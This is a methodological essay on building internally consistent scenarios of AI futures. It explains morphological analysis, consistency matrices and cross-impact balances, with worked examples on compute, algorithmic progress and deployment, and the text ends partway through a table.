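# Building consistent scenarios of AI futures and linking them to quantitative models

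## What a scenario is and what it means to check one

A scenario describes one possible future, which need not be the most likely one. Planners write scenarios when too much is uncertain for a single estimate to be useful, and they test a policy or an investment against several of them. Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, trace the practice to the years between the Second World War and the Cold War and credit the oil company Shell with taking it into business. Climate and energy researchers later tied their stories to numerical models. Since 2023, government offices and think tanks have applied the practice to artificial intelligence (AI), where nobody knows how fast the technology will improve, who will control it or how much work it will replace. A story about so many uncertain things can contradict itself without its author noticing, and a reader may have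 no way to test it. Scenario builders have two main remedies. They can list the possible states of each uncertain factor and discard inconsistent combinations, and they can tie the story to a quantitative model.

A forecast, unlike a scenario, states how likely an outcome is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. A survey one year earlier had given 2060. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has used scenarios for decades. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines them as coherent, internally consistent and plausible images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods". According to the report, a scenario often consists of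 a storyline, which is the narrative, and projections, which are model estimates of single elements such as emissions or economic growth. A projection may have a probability attached even though the scenario as a whole does not.

Sarma and colleagues justify planning without agreed probabilities by pointing to defence ministries, which prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is. However, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures without assessing their likelihoods, so a department that can prepare for only two of them has to estimate the odds itself.

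Some authors follow a single path in great detail, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*, and others write a set of alternatives. Detail makes a path vivid and its causal steps easier to criticize, but it also makes the whole path less probable. If a story has twenty steps, and each is 90 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all twenty happen is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. The same calculation applies to each scenario in a set, but a set can show how differently things could go. This is why most writers on method want scenarios that are dissimilar as well as internally consistent, as Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) note in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*.

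### Four boxes and six factors

The quickest way to get a set of scenarios is the two-axis method, or 2×2 matrix, which the Government Office for Science explains in its manual *The Futures Toolkit*. Workshop participants start with a list of ten or more very important developments that could go either way. They turn each one into a line between two opposite outcomes, for example from high and steady productivity growth to low and fluctuating growth. They sort the lines into two clusters that should be independent, and cross the clusters to make four boxes. Then they describe life in each box and name it. For a project on how British society might reach net zero emissions, the office used one axis for economic growth and technical progress and another for social cohesion and trust in institutions. The four stories included Slow Lane Society and Atomised Society. The workshop takes at least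 four or five hours. UNDP's *Embedding Foresight in CPD*, a guide for UN development planners, recommends the method to teams that are short of time.

The net zero example also shows what the method leaves out. Its growth axis combines productivity, the relative price of low-carbon transport, and investment in new housing that meets net zero standards. Because all three move together along the axis, none of the four boxes includes a country with strong productivity growth where high-carbon transport is still the cheapest choice, though such a country could exist.

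Roth and colleagues object that the usual two-axis method admits a third factor only as a replacement. If one of the four boxes looks implausible, the planners conclude that their axes depend on each other, merge them into one and add the next factor on the list as the second axis. To show how much this can hide, Roth and colleagues took a published four-box map of the digital transformation. One axis ran from laissez-faire to proactive public policy, the other from business process management to collaborative management. They treated each of the four poles as a separate yes-or-no question, which gives 2^4 = 16 combinations. The map showed only four. The count probably overstates the loss, because some of the missing twelve look like contradictions. For example, a policy seemingly can't be both laissez-faire and proactive, although Roth and colleagues can imagine an entrepreneurial state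 competing with private firms in a free market. Still, planners ought to give a reason for leaving a combination out, and the two-axis method has no step for this.

The Government Office for Science names six factors for AI: capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. A configuration is one state chosen for every factor, so if each factor has only two states, there are 2^6 = 64 configurations. A planner can choose two of the six factors as axes in 15 ways. Each box in the resulting grid fixes two factors and leaves four open, so it contains 16 configurations, and the person who writes its story picks one of them, often without knowing it. The office actually scores its factors from 1 to 5, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 configurations.

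The arts and research network FoAM suggests drawing several two-axis matrices when there are more than three uncertainties, since people struggle to picture more dimensions. Each matrix stays readable, but a factor in one can still contradict a factor in another. The alternative is to keep all the factors together and rule out incompatible combinations with a consistency matrix, a table that records whether each pair of states is compatible. For the first edition of its AI scenarios, the office had five factors with two extremes each. It cut the 32 combinations to 13, and experts then voted for the final five.

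### Compute, algorithms and deployment

The two-axis method also needs independent axes, which are hard to find in AI because the main drivers of progress affect one another. The three most important drivers are compute, algorithms and deployment. Compute is the processing power and hardware that developers need to build and run AI systems. A company that fills a second data centre with as many chips as the first has doubled its compute. Algorithms are the methods by which a system learns and works. They improve when, for example, a new training method achieves the same result with fewer chips. Deployment is the use of AI in the world. The Government Office for Science cites the example of ChatGPT, which grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025.

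Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms by how much compute they save. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as its reference point. Between 2019 and 2026, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly checks progress in more general capabilities by looking for later models that match earlier ones with less compute.

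This way of counting makes it possible to combine two drivers in one number:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A laboratory with twice the chips, and with methods that need a third of the computation, has six times the effective compute. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, made the same calculation for the whole field. By its figures, training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute was growing by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as the key input that determines everything else.

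The multiplication assumes that each factor can change while the other stays fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. By its extrapolation, two innovations account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023. The first was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that underlies today's language models. The second was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data. Both save more computation in larger training runs, so much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may be a by-product of growing compute. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of its own model, which reduces algorithms to a single dimension and ignores how improvements vary with scale. A scenario in which compute stops growing but algorithms improve as before therefore needs a justification.

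The drivers also form a loop. Deployment brings in revenue, which pays for compute. Researchers use compute to run experiments that help them find better algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories often devote a large part of their compute to such experiments. Better algorithms make AI cheaper and more capable, which widens deployment. CFG cites an estimate that the price of running a model fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of capability.

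Compute growth depends on investors as well as revenue. By CFG's figures, OpenAI earned between €6.5 billion and €7.4 billion in 2024 and still had a negative cash flow, so investors were paying for part of the expansion in the hope of later revenue. If they lose patience, compute growth can slow while deployment is still rising.

How much the loop amplifies a change depends on every link in it. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. In an example with invented numbers, 1 percent more revenue buys 0.8 percent more compute, 1 percent more compute improves algorithms by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent better algorithms raise revenue by 0.5 percent. One trip round the loop then turns a 1 percent gain into 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2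 percent. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one weak link is enough to damp the whole loop. Someone who writes a scenario in which deployment stalls but compute keeps growing at its old pace therefore has to explain where the money for chips comes from.

### Four senses of "checkable"

That last demand is for internal consistency, which is only one of the things people may mean by checking a scenario. A scenario is *internally consistent* when no part of it rules out another. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, calls this test a substitute for empirical validation, which is impossible for events that have not happened, and treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for plausibility. The result depends on the criterion, since two states that can coexist may still fail a test of whether the forces at work in the scenario would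 lead to them. It also depends on judgement, because experts may rule out a combination that could happen. For example, the Government Office for Science generally assumes in its scenarios that more capable AI means wider adoption, but it concedes that high capability could go with low adoption if access is restricted or if law and habit stand in the way.

A scenario is *traceable* when an outsider can reproduce its result from its stated assumptions. Kosow uses the word in a weaker sense, to mean that people can follow how a scenario came about, and asks its builders four questions about which developments they considered, how they thought these affect one another, how they put each scenario together, and why they chose this set of scenarios over another. Kosow tried the questions on two projects, one on the environment in Germany in 2030 and one on Lima's water supply in 2040, drawing on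 32 interviews. People could readily trace the developments, but outsiders and those unfamiliar with the method had difficulty with the other three. CFG's figure of 12 to 15 is traceable even in the strict sense, since anyone can redo the multiplication. The first edition of the UK scenarios is only partly so. Anyone can get from five two-ended factors to 32 combinations, but the builders cut 13 factors to five by a vote, which can't be reproduced from the stated assumptions.

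A scenario is *gradable* if it makes claims that can be checked against observations by a given date. "European firms adopt more AI" is too vague, because measures of adoption differ widely. According to figures CFG collected, Eurostat found that 8 percent of EU enterprises used AI in 2023, while a survey by the consultancy Strand Partners found 33 percent. A gradable claim names the measure, the threshold and the date, for instance that Eurostat's figure will exceed 40 percent by the end of 2028. A missed date means that the world has left the path described, which anyone still planning for that path should know. It is not evidence of poor foresight, since the scenario was never a prediction. Sarma and colleagues want planners to decide in advance which signs would show that a scenario no longer fits. For example, the assumptions behind slower scenarios would need revision if AI systems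 completed software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automated more than half of AI research. These signs are concrete, but they would need dates before anyone could grade a scenario by them.

An observation is *discriminating* if it is clearly more probable when one scenario in a set is unfolding than when another is. Judging this requires no view on how likely the scenarios themselves are, so even authors who refuse to give odds can look for such observations.

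Two of the five UK scenarios show that a prediction can be checkable without helping to tell scenarios apart. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, AI systems write nearly all code by 2030, and a market correction hits the AI industry in 2028. Once someone has defined how large a fall counts as a correction, it will be possible to check by the end of 2028 whether one has happened. But if it has, a minister still won't know which of the two scenarios is unfolding. Cyberattacks would be a better guide, because defences generally keep pace with AI-enabled attacks in Slow Burn but fall behind in Open Frontier.

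## Listing the factors and removing contradictory combinations

Planners have a settled routine for only one of the four kinds of check, internal consistency. They list all their uncertain factors, with the possible states of each, in one table called the morphological field. They then compare the states two at a time, cross out the pairs that cannot occur together, and delete every configuration that contains a crossed-out pair. The remaining configurations are candidates for stories. The routine grew out of engineering, though the man who devised the table did not compare pairs.

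### From jet engines to futures

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed the table in the 1940s. Zwicky (1948), in *Fritz Zwicky: Halley lecture*, told an Oxford audience that his method was "nothing more than an orderly way of looking at things". He wanted to survey every possible solution to a large problem so that people could choose among them on better grounds than chance. His motive came from the Second World War. He argued that not even the richest nation could afford to try every line of technical development haphazardly, and he had used the method on jet engines when there was wartime money to build them. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes his later study of propulsion, which combined six factors with four, four, three, three, two and two states, giving 576 conceivable types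 of engine.

Zwicky examined each combination as a whole. *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey 1998) gives a small example similar to his. A device can receive, pass on and store energy, each in any of the same five forms, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 chains. The chain "kinetic, electrical, chemical" could be a hydroelectric plant that charges a battery, and "chemical, thermal, kinetic" could be a combustion engine that spins a flywheel. Anyone who works through all 125 has to reject the impossible ones while staying alert to odd ones that nobody has thought of, and it is hard to do both.

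Morphological analysis was later applied to futures. According to Álvarez and Ritchey, the nuclear weapons designer Theodore Taylor, who knew Zwicky's work, used the method in 1967 to survey nuclear threats from non-state groups. Russell Rhyne, who worked with the Stanford Research Institute, developed Taylor's study into a general scenario technique called field anomaly relaxation. Late in life Rhyne sometimes claimed to have invented morphological analysis independently of Zwicky, but Álvarez and Ritchey write that his own earlier work contradicts this. They still credit him with the modern layout of the morphological field and with the practice of judging the complete table of pairs. Ute von Reibnitz separately developed a pairwise test at the research institute Battelle.

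FoAM's *Field Anomaly Relaxation* describes the four steps of Rhyne's procedure in extracts from two practitioners, Guy Duczynski and Geoffrey Coyle. The team first makes a loose sketch of some alternative futures. It then builds the table, eliminates the pairs that cannot coexist, and arranges the surviving configurations on a tree whose branches lead from one condition to the next. The tree is needed because each configuration is a snapshot that doesn't show how the world got there. Rhyne did all this by hand and often made mistakes in listing the surviving configurations. In his own texts, he calls the factors "sectors" and the states "factors".

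In 1995, Tom Ritchey and his colleagues at the Swedish defence research agency began doing this work with software instead of by hand. They had started the project a few years earlier to extend ordinary typologies, and Ritchey (2009) writes in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* that they thought their approach was new until they came across Zwicky's work. By 2009 the software had been used in about 80 projects. It lists the consistent combinations without error, and it lets a user fix one factor and see which states of the others remain possible. In a field on climate and conflict, for example, a user could choose a warming of 6 to 8 degrees and compare what followed for the Baltic and for southern Europe.

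### A table for Norway

Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes how a small group of experts filled in such a table to prepare scenarios for Norway's Defence Study 2007. They wanted the set to cover every external challenge to the country's security, including rare ones, since armed forces exist for war and wars are rare. To find their factors, they asked who could threaten Norway, what the attacker would want, how it would proceed and what means it would use.

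For each factor, the group first chose the two extremes and then filled in the values between them. The actor could be a state, a network, a business enterprise or one or more individuals. Goals ranged from regime change down to economic gain. The group listed eight methods, from military control of the entire territory to ordinary crime, and six kinds of means, the last of which was "other means".

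That last entry is needed because the states of a factor should be exhaustive, meaning that one of them must apply whatever happens. They should also be mutually exclusive, so that only one applies. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, allows lists in which several entries can apply at once, provided that the modeller treats them accordingly. One example is a list of industries that use AI, since banks and hospitals can both use it. But then a configuration no longer takes exactly one entry per factor, so the simple formulas below do not apply. Coyle adds a quick test of the whole table. If no configuration in it describes the present, something is fundamentally wrong with the factors or their states.

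Let v₁, v₂ and so on up to v_N be the numbers of states of N factors. Then

number of configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

The consistency matrix needs one cell for every pair of states from different factors:

number of pair cells = the sum of v_i × v_j over all pairs of factors i and j

There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of factors. Norway's field has 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations. It has six pairs of factors, and the cells add up to 16 + 32 + 24 + 32 + 24 + 48 = 176. In a field this size the saving is modest, but it grows fast. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, works out the numbers for factors with four states each:

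| Factors | Pairs of factors | Pair cells to judge | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 21 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 36 | 576 | 262,144 |

Each extra factor multiplies the number of configurations by four but adds only 16 cells to the table for each factor already there. A group can judge the 576 pairs in a few long sessions, whereas judging all 262,144 configurations would be impossible.

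### What a cross in the matrix means

For each cell of the matrix, the group asks whether the two states can exist together. Incompatibility is mutual, so the group only needs to fill in half the matrix. Cross-impact balances (CIB), a related method that scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders another, needs both halves because one state's effect on another can differ from the reverse effect.

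People cross out pairs for three kinds of reasons, and Ritchey wants each exclusion labelled by kind. Logical exclusions follow from the meaning of the words, so they need no evidence. In a Swedish analysis of bomb shelters, one factor included a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter, while another included the option of building only in the largest cities. Some modellers regard such a contradiction as a design fault, because well-chosen factors should not overlap in meaning. Ritchey disagrees because one factor came from a technical and economic study and the other from a government programme, and it was useful for the client to see the conflict between them.

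Empirical exclusions depend on knowledge of the world. Analysts at a disaster research centre in Kobe ruled out combining earthquakes with prevention of the hazard, since no one can yet stop an earthquake. Unlike logical exclusions, empirical ones can become outdated when technology or politics changes.

Normative exclusions rule out combinations that people find unacceptable. Swedish fire chiefs agreed that the state could give every brigade specialized equipment for chemical accidents, but they considered this bad policy where crews weren't trained to use it. Other exclusions are ethical, such as limits on the purposes for which a school may assess its pupils' moral values. Normative exclusions are legitimate in a table of policy options but hazardous in a table of futures, because they remove the undesirable futures that most need a plan.

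Analysts must also choose a scale for rating each pair. Zwicky and Rhyne allowed only yes or no. Von Reibnitz used five levels, and Ritchey usually works with three: a hyphen for a good fit, K for a pair that is possible but unlikely or awkward, and X for one that is impossible. Only an X removes configurations, while a K marks them for review. People are tempted to add up scores on finer scales, which can go wrong. On a scale from −2 to 2, a configuration whose three pairs score 2, 2 and −2 totals 2 and ranks above one with 0, 0 and 1, even though its −2 pair is a contradiction. The lowest score must therefore rule out a configuration regardless of its total. Ritchey also warns against using more levels than the experts' knowledge can support.

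Much of the benefit comes from the arguments people have during the exercise. Ritchey calls it a "garbage detector", because a vague state seems fine in a list, but its vagueness becomes obvious once somebody has to say what it is compatible with. If two neighbouring states receive the same marks in every cell, the group can merge them. If the group keeps answering "it depends" for a state, that state is too broad and needs splitting. Sometimes a state is incompatible with every state of some other factor, which would remove it from the results without anyone noticing. Ritchey's software doesn't allow this and requires the group to add a state such as "none of the above".

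### How 768 became 12

Ritchey reports that pairwise exclusions typically remove 90 or even 99 percent of a field. In one version of the bomb shelter field, 45 of 2,304 configurations survived, a cut of 98 percent. A reduction this large does not show that the judgements behind it were good, because much of it comes from multiplication. A configuration of six factors contains 15 pairs of values and survives only if every pair is allowed. If a group ruled out a fifth of all pairs at random, on average 0.8^15 of the configurations would survive, or 3.5 percent. With ten factors there are 45 pairs per configuration, and ruling out a tenth of all pairs at random would leave on average 0.9^45, less than 1 percent.

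With only four factors, the Norwegian group had to rule out a much larger share of pairs to get a similar result. It crossed out about two thirds of the 176 pairs, which left 12 of the 768 configurations. Johansen grouped these into six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and military peacetime operations. Limited attack, for instance, covers three configurations in which a state uses limited military force to extract political concessions. The state may occupy part of the country, deny access to an area, or strike infrastructure or the population.

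One of the crosses records the group's judgement that a state could not take military control of all of Norway. This exclusion is empirical rather than logical, since states have conquered whole countries. The experts could think of only one candidate, Russia, and judged that it lacked the capacity, given the forces it would have to assemble, the time this would take and the defence that Norway and NATO could mount meanwhile. The cell pairs one of four actors with one of eight methods, so the cross removed 768/32 = 24 configurations. It also removed regime change from the set, because the group thought that regime change required control of the entire territory. If the experts had allowed this pairing, an invasion to replace the government would presumably have become the gravest scenario on the list. They may well have been right to exclude it, but their judgement depends on the military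 balance, which could change.

In all twelve surviving combinations, only businesses and individuals act for economic gain. This gap is easier to question because it leaves out organized crime, which is surely a network, and states that steal for money. Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the group changes doubtful cells and checks which combinations return. The cells that pair networks and states with economic gain would be good ones to start with.

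### Three drivers and 27 futures

The same procedure works for compute, algorithms and deployment. The Centre for Future Generations has built a larger field for AI, but three factors are enough to show how the procedure works. Compute growth can be fast, slowing or flat, and algorithmic progress can be accelerating, steady or stalled. Deployment can be economy-wide, confined to a few sectors, or restricted, meaning that law or the developers keep most would-be users out.

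These nine states need careful definitions. Compute could shrink, for example after a war that destroyed chip factories, so "flat" has to include falling. "A few sectors" must mean that other sectors could use AI but don't, or it overlaps with "restricted". The table passes Coyle's test, since the combination of fast compute, steady algorithms and use in a few sectors roughly describes 2024.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations and, by coincidence, also 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 pair cells. (A fourth factor with three states would make 81 configurations and 54 cells.) Suppose that a group crosses out three pairs:

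| | Fast compute | Slowing compute | Flat compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating algorithms | – | – | X |
| Steady algorithms | – | – | – |
| Stalled algorithms | – | – | – |
| Economy-wide deployment | – | – | X |
| A few sectors | – | – | – |
| Restricted deployment | X | – | – |

The table leaves out the nine cells that pair algorithms with deployment, none of which contains an X. Each X rules out three configurations, one for each state of the remaining factor. The three Xs rule out eight configurations rather than nine, because the one with flat compute, accelerating algorithms and economy-wide deployment contains two excluded pairs. Of the 27 configurations, 19 remain, of which six have fast compute, nine have slowing compute and four have flat compute.

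All three crosses are empirical judgments, and an informed person could reject any of them. For example, fast compute could occur alongside restricted deployment, even though chips cost money and a product that few may use earns little. A government that wanted AI for its armed forces could pay for the chips and keep everyone else out, and private investors have been willing to fund compute well ahead of revenue.

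Flat compute may be compatible with economy-wide deployment, although the two seem contradictory because serving a whole economy takes a great many chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute that each task needs. AI could also spread through the economy while compute was still growing fast, and stay there after the growth had stopped. To account for that history, a planner would have to allow the pair or define the factor as the growth of deployment instead of its level. Rhyne's tree helps here because it makes people consider which configuration comes before which.

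Accelerating algorithms and flat compute are marked as contradictory because researchers need chips for experiments, and because the largest measured efficiency gains mainly benefited bigger training runs. But researchers who are short of chips have more reason to look for ways to use less compute, and AI systems that help design experiments might get more out of each one. I am not confident either way.

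If the group drops the first cross, 22 configurations remain. If it drops either of the other two instead, 21 remain. The group could also mark all three pairs K, meaning possible but doubtful. All 27 configurations then stay on the list. Nineteen have no doubtful pair, seven have one and one has two. K seems the better mark for judgements as shaky as these, though it makes the list longer. Long lists are common in this work. According to Ritchey, fields about the distant future often keep many configurations because few developments that far off can be excluded with confidence.

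### When every pair passes and the whole fails

Judging factors in pairs can miss contradictions among three factors, however good the experts are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accelerating research and economy-wide deployment each need 60 units of compute in the same year, and that 100 units are available if compute growth slows and 150 if it stays fast. Any two of slow compute growth, accelerating research and economy-wide deployment can occur together, but all three cannot, because research and deployment together need 120 units. In reality, both activities do run on the same kinds of chips.

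Slowing compute provides 100 units, so it is compatible with either accelerating research or economy-wide deployment, each of which needs 60. Accelerating research and economy-wide deployment are compatible with each other because together they need 120 units and fast compute provides 150. All three cells therefore get a hyphen. The 19 surviving combinations still include a world with slowing compute, accelerating research and economy-wide deployment, which is impossible because it needs 120 units and has only 100.

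The third answer is the problem, because an expert who says that accelerating research and economy-wide deployment can coexist is assuming fast compute without saying so, and the cell has no place to record that condition. The same problem can arise with any resource that several factors draw on, such as electricity, engineers or a state budget.

Crossing out every combination of accelerating research with economy-wide deployment would exclude too much. It would remove the impossible configuration, but also the possible one with fast compute, where 150 units are available and only 120 are needed. The list would shrink to 17 configurations instead of the correct 18. Ritchey similarly warns that a direct exclusion between two factors that constrain each other only through a third over-constrains the model. He finds that beginners tend to look for incompatibilities between every pair of factors.

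A better repair is to examine whole configurations after the pairs. Rhyne's method includes this, and *Futures Map*, a teaching text with exercises for military planners, presents it as the second half of the filtering step. Coyle asks whether one could imagine a world like each surviving configuration. He wants the team to discuss this around a table, with no one at a computer, and to keep a record, because it sometimes has to reinstate a combination it wrongly threw out. He estimates that a full cycle of the method takes about 20 person-weeks. A team can easily discuss 19 configurations this way, but cutting a field of 100,000 by 99 percent still leaves 1,000. People who judge a world by its overall feel may also miss that 60 and 60 add up to more than 100.

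Testing states three at a time is more systematic but takes more work, since six factors with four states each have 240 pairs and 1,280 triples. A group can save effort by testing only the triples whose factors share a resource, as they do here. Testing triples would still miss conflicts among four or more states.

One can also make the conflict show up in pairs by adding a fourth factor, priority for compute, with the states "research first", "customers first" and "both in full". Slowing compute is incompatible with "both in full", which takes 120 units. Accelerating research is incompatible with "customers first", and economy-wide deployment is incompatible with "research first". A world with slowing compute, accelerating research and economy-wide deployment therefore has no possible state for the fourth factor, and ordinary pair tests remove it. With fast compute, the same combination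 remains possible under "both in full". The new factor doubles the number of cells to 54, and some worlds will appear twice with different priorities. But it also makes explicit who gets the chips when there are too few, which the scenario writer would have to decide anyway.

All these repairs depend on somebody noticing the shared budget. Arithmetic would reveal the conflict directly, but a consistency matrix contains no quantities. This is a good reason to link a scenario to a numerical model, even a very small one.

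### Consistent, likely and true

A common objection is that consistency proves very little, which is fair as a warning about how people use these lists. Johansen concedes that the procedure shows only whether a configuration could exist in the real world, not how likely it is.

The share of surviving configurations that contain a given state depends on how finely the group divided its factors, so it can't serve as a probability, though readers tend to treat it as one. Six of the 19 AI configurations, or about 32 percent, have economy-wide deployment. If the group splits "a few sectors" into "software only" and "software and finance", and treats both as it treated the original state, 27 configurations survive. Six of them still have economy-wide deployment, so the split alone lowers its share to 22 percent.

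Consistency doesn't guarantee truth either. If everyone in the room believes that only a shortage of chips holds algorithms back, their crosses will agree with one another and with that belief, even if it is wrong. Ritchey grants that the output is no better than the input. Testing pairs also can't reveal a factor that nobody listed. The three-factor field leaves out the theft of an AI model and a treaty between states, so none of its 27 configurations will prompt a story about either. Johansen doesn't guarantee that the Norwegian field is complete, despite the care that went into it.

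The procedure can narrow the argument to single cells, where it is easier to have. Wrongly removing a configuration is worse than wrongly keeping one, because a planner can read an extra configuration in a few minutes, but nobody prepares for one that is no longer on the list. The person who wants to put a cross in a cell should therefore bear the burden of proof. Ritchey asks groups to write down their reasons during the session, while they still remember them, and to be ready to defend the cells they leave open too.

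Outsiders can join that argument only if they can see the cells. Johansen explained only a few of the 176 decisions but printed the whole matrix, so any reader can reverse the judgement about Russia and list the surviving combinations again. When Ritchey described the Swedish armed forces' scenario fields in 2009, the details of their consistency judgements were still restricted, so readers could see the tables and some of the results but could not reproduce them.

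## Cross-impact balances: scoring how factors push on one another

An open cell in a consistency matrix means only that two states can occur together. For example, fast compute growth can coexist with stalled algorithms, but researchers with plenty of chips usually find better methods, so something else in the scenario would have to hold them back. Cross-impact methods account for such pressures. For each pair of factors, people judge whether a state of one promotes or hinders a state of the other, and a calculation combines their judgements.

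Theodore Gordon and H. Hayward published the first cross-impact method in 1968. Participants gave each event on a list a starting probability and estimated how much its occurrence would raise or lower the probability of every other event. A computer took the events in random order, decided by chance whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of those still to come. After many runs, the share in which an event happened became its revised probability. *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2013) quotes Olaf Helmer, who helped to inspire the method, as calling cross-impact analysis a substitute for a "wished-for but nonexistent theory" of how events in different fields affect one another.

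People find it hard to give probabilities that are consistent with one another, even when each looks reasonable alone. Suppose someone gives event A a 50 percent chance, event B a 20 percent chance, and B a 60 percent chance if A happens. The chance of both happening would then be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent, which is impossible because B has only a 20 percent chance of happening at all. Critics also objected that expert judgements could not support such elaborate calculations, as Weimer-Jehle (2009) reports in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*.

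Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances (CIB) in 2001 for a German study of liberalized electricity markets and published the method internationally in 2006. He replaced the probabilities with whole-number scores, and the random draws with sums that anyone can check by hand. He still wanted a calculation, because people can't keep track of many influences at once. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) gives the example of ten factors, which have 90 possible influences on one another, of which typically about half matter. Someone building a scenario by intuition would have to weigh some 45 influences together, but psychological experiments indicate that people can reliably handle only about seven interacting items, or fewer.

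### The matrix and the consistency rule

The cross-impact matrix has a row for every state as a source of influence and a column for every state as a target. To fill in a cell, an expert supposes only that factor X is in state x, and judges whether X's direct influence promotes or hinders factor Y being in state y. The usual scale runs from −3 (strongly hinders) through 0 (no influence) to +3 (strongly promotes). Experts should leave out indirect influences, because the calculation already follows chains from one factor to the next and would count them twice. Weimer-Jehle recommends that a source state's scores across all the states of a target factor add up to zero, since promoting one state means hindering the others.

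To test a configuration, the analyst takes the rows of its chosen states and adds them up column by column. The total for a state is its impact score, and the scores of all the states of one factor make up the factor's impact balance. Let z_i be the state chosen for factor i, and let C_ij(k, l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j. The impact score of state l is

θ_j(l) = the sum of C_ij(z_i, l) over all factors i

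and the configuration is consistent if, for every factor j and every state l of that factor,

θ_j(z_j) ≥ θ_j(l)

For each factor, the rest of the configuration must not favour any other state more than the chosen one, though ties are allowed.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3^5 = 243 configurations, and only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. Max's indifference inclines Ray to be indifferent too, and for the others indifference scores as high as the alternatives, which is enough for consistency. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same view in both solutions although neither influences the other directly, because Ray influences Helen, who influences Tom.

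An analyst can also measure how inconsistent a configuration is. For each factor, the analyst subtracts the chosen state's score from the highest score in that factor's balance. The largest difference is the configuration's inconsistency score. In a small example from Lloyd and Schweizer, high income per person, high education and a low world population support one another. If education is low instead, the inconsistency score is 33, because one chosen state scores −20 while another state of the same factor scores 13.

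CIB is stricter than pairwise exclusion because the chosen states must have support, while a consistency matrix requires only that they not conflict. This is why CIB produces short lists of consistent configurations. In Weimer-Jehle's matrix for an imaginary country, Somewhereland, only ten of the 486 configurations are consistent. But CIB is also laxer in one way, because no single cell can rule out a configuration. Tom Ritchey's warning that a good total can hide a contradiction applies here too, so a planner who knows that two states exclude each other should remove that pair before calculating any totals.

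### Following the pushes

An inconsistent configuration contains at least one factor whose balance favours a different state. The analyst can switch every such factor to its highest-scoring state, work out the new balances and repeat, a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls succession. In the five-person example, succession from one starting configuration takes five steps to reach the solution in which Nancy and Max agree. The number of configurations is finite, so succession always ends either in a consistent configuration, which no longer changes, or in a cycle.

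Instead of switching all the mismatched factors together, the analyst can let each factor move just one step along its scale, change only the factor with the largest mismatch, or rank the factors by speed and change the fastest mismatched one first. All four rules lead to the same consistent configurations, but they can produce different cycles, and the number of starting points that end in each consistent configuration can differ.

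### Three drivers, eight configurations

A matrix for compute (C), algorithms (A) and deployment (D) can be small enough to solve on paper if each driver is either high (+) or low (−). The scores in this one are invented. Each number is the score that a high source gives to the high state of the target:

| Source (high) | High compute | High algorithms | High deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | | +2 | +1 |
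| Algorithms | +1 | | +2 |
| Deployment | +2 | −1 | |

The three scores of +2 form the familiar loop in which deployment pays for compute, compute improves algorithms and better algorithms widen deployment. The one negative score reflects the chips and engineers that a company diverts from research to serve many customers. When the source is low, every score changes sign. Each target's low state gets the opposite of its high state's score, so a driver should be high when the total for its high state is positive and low when that total is negative.

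For the configuration with high compute, high algorithms and low deployment, or ++−, the total for high compute is 1 − 2 = −1. The total for high algorithms is 2 + 1 = 3, and for high deployment it is 1 + 2 = 3. Compute ought to be low and deployment ought to be high, so the configuration is inconsistent. The table gives the totals for all eight, in the order C, A, D, together with the result of switching all mismatched drivers at once:

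| Configuration | High compute | High algorithms | High deployment | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | 3 | 1 | 3 | stays |
| ++− | −1 | 3 | 3 | −++ |
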